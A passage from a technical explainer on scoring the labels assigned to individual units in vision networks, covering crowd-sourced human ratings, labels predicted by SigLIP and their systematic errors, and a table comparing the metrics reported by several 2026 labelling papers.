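| Pug | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

At the Mechanical Turk prices above, having three people judge 15 images would cost $0.18 per label, a twelfth of the cost of the correlation study. Fifteen images give only a rough estimate of recall, but that is enough to distinguish a recall of 0.01 from a recall of 1.

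The selection of images matters more than their number. If raters see only the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly, and all of them show pugs, the label "pug" gets perfect recall and precision, and even the combined score doesn't reveal that the label is too narrow. Raters should see a random sample of all the images above the activation cutoff, and the cutoff must be low enough to include the unit's weaker responses.

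The resulting F1 doesn't describe any single dataset, because its recall depends on how common each kind of dog is in the natural images and its precision depends on what the generator tends to produce. It is useful for comparing labels for one unit if the generator depicts them all reasonably well, but small differences between units mean little.

### Labels predicted by a model

A vision-language model such as SigLIP can estimate whether each image in the dataset shows the concept. These estimates can be used to compute every score in the earlier sections, including correlation and AUPRC. The model can also label the control images in a method like *CoSy*, which would solve the problem of unlabelled positives. Processing the ImageNet validation set with SigLIP takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and the results can be reused for any number of labels.

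Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone had an error only about 15% higher than that of their human study on the ten test units. It was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label with the constant prior. They advise using SigLIP alone for budgets below 100 ratings per label, combining it with human raters between 100 and 1,000, and using raters alone above that.

A model's errors are a bigger problem than these averages suggest, because they can be systematic. Suppose the model tends to label snowy images "husky". A unit that responds to snow will then correlate with "husky", and adding more images won't help, because the model will repeat the error on new snow scenes. Human raters who make unrelated mistakes don't create this kind of false match.

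The risk is greatest when the same model chooses the label and scores it. If SigLIP confuses snow with huskies, a labelling method that uses SigLIP may label the snow unit "husky", and SigLIP will then give that label a high score. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated their analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior and got a similar ranking of methods, but a newer model from the same family may make the same mistakes. A model from another family, or a few human ratings with a constant prior, would be a better check.

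Scoring with model-predicted labels also shows the drawback of a restricted vocabulary. Oikarinen and colleagues think Network Dissection's labels had low correlations because Broden lacks many of the animal species that late units in ImageNet networks respond to. The labels' mean correlation was only 0.034 on the vision transformer, but that test was particularly unfair because Network Dissection could only be run by copying each of the transformer's single values across a whole map.

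### Scores in labelling papers from 2026

Recent papers on labelling methods still differ in the scores they report.

| Paper | Scores | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrastive Semantic Projection* | Inverse AUC on generated images | A label unrelated to the unit, and often one that is too broad | A label that is too narrow |
| | Correlation on generated images | Errors in both directions, if the images' labels are complete | Responses to things that nobody generated |
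| *LINE* | Inverse AUC and mean activation difference on generated images | A label unrelated to the unit, and often one that is too broad | A label that is too narrow |
| | Correlation on natural images | Errors in both directions | Errors shared with the source of the concept labels |
| *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* | Mean activation rate | A label whose images don't activate the unit | Other things that activate the unit |

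For a broad label, the first three scores on generated images also depend on how varied the generator's pictures are. A mean activation rate is most like precision. It can confirm that a unit responds to pugs, but it can't distinguish that unit from one that responds to all dogs.

The correlation reported in *LINE* is useful for another reason. *LINE*'s search favours labels whose generated images activate the unit strongly, and Zaigrajew and colleagues note that *CoSy* makes its test images in a similar way. The first two scores therefore partly repeat the test used in the search. The correlation on natural images is more independent evidence that *LINE*'s labels describe the units well.
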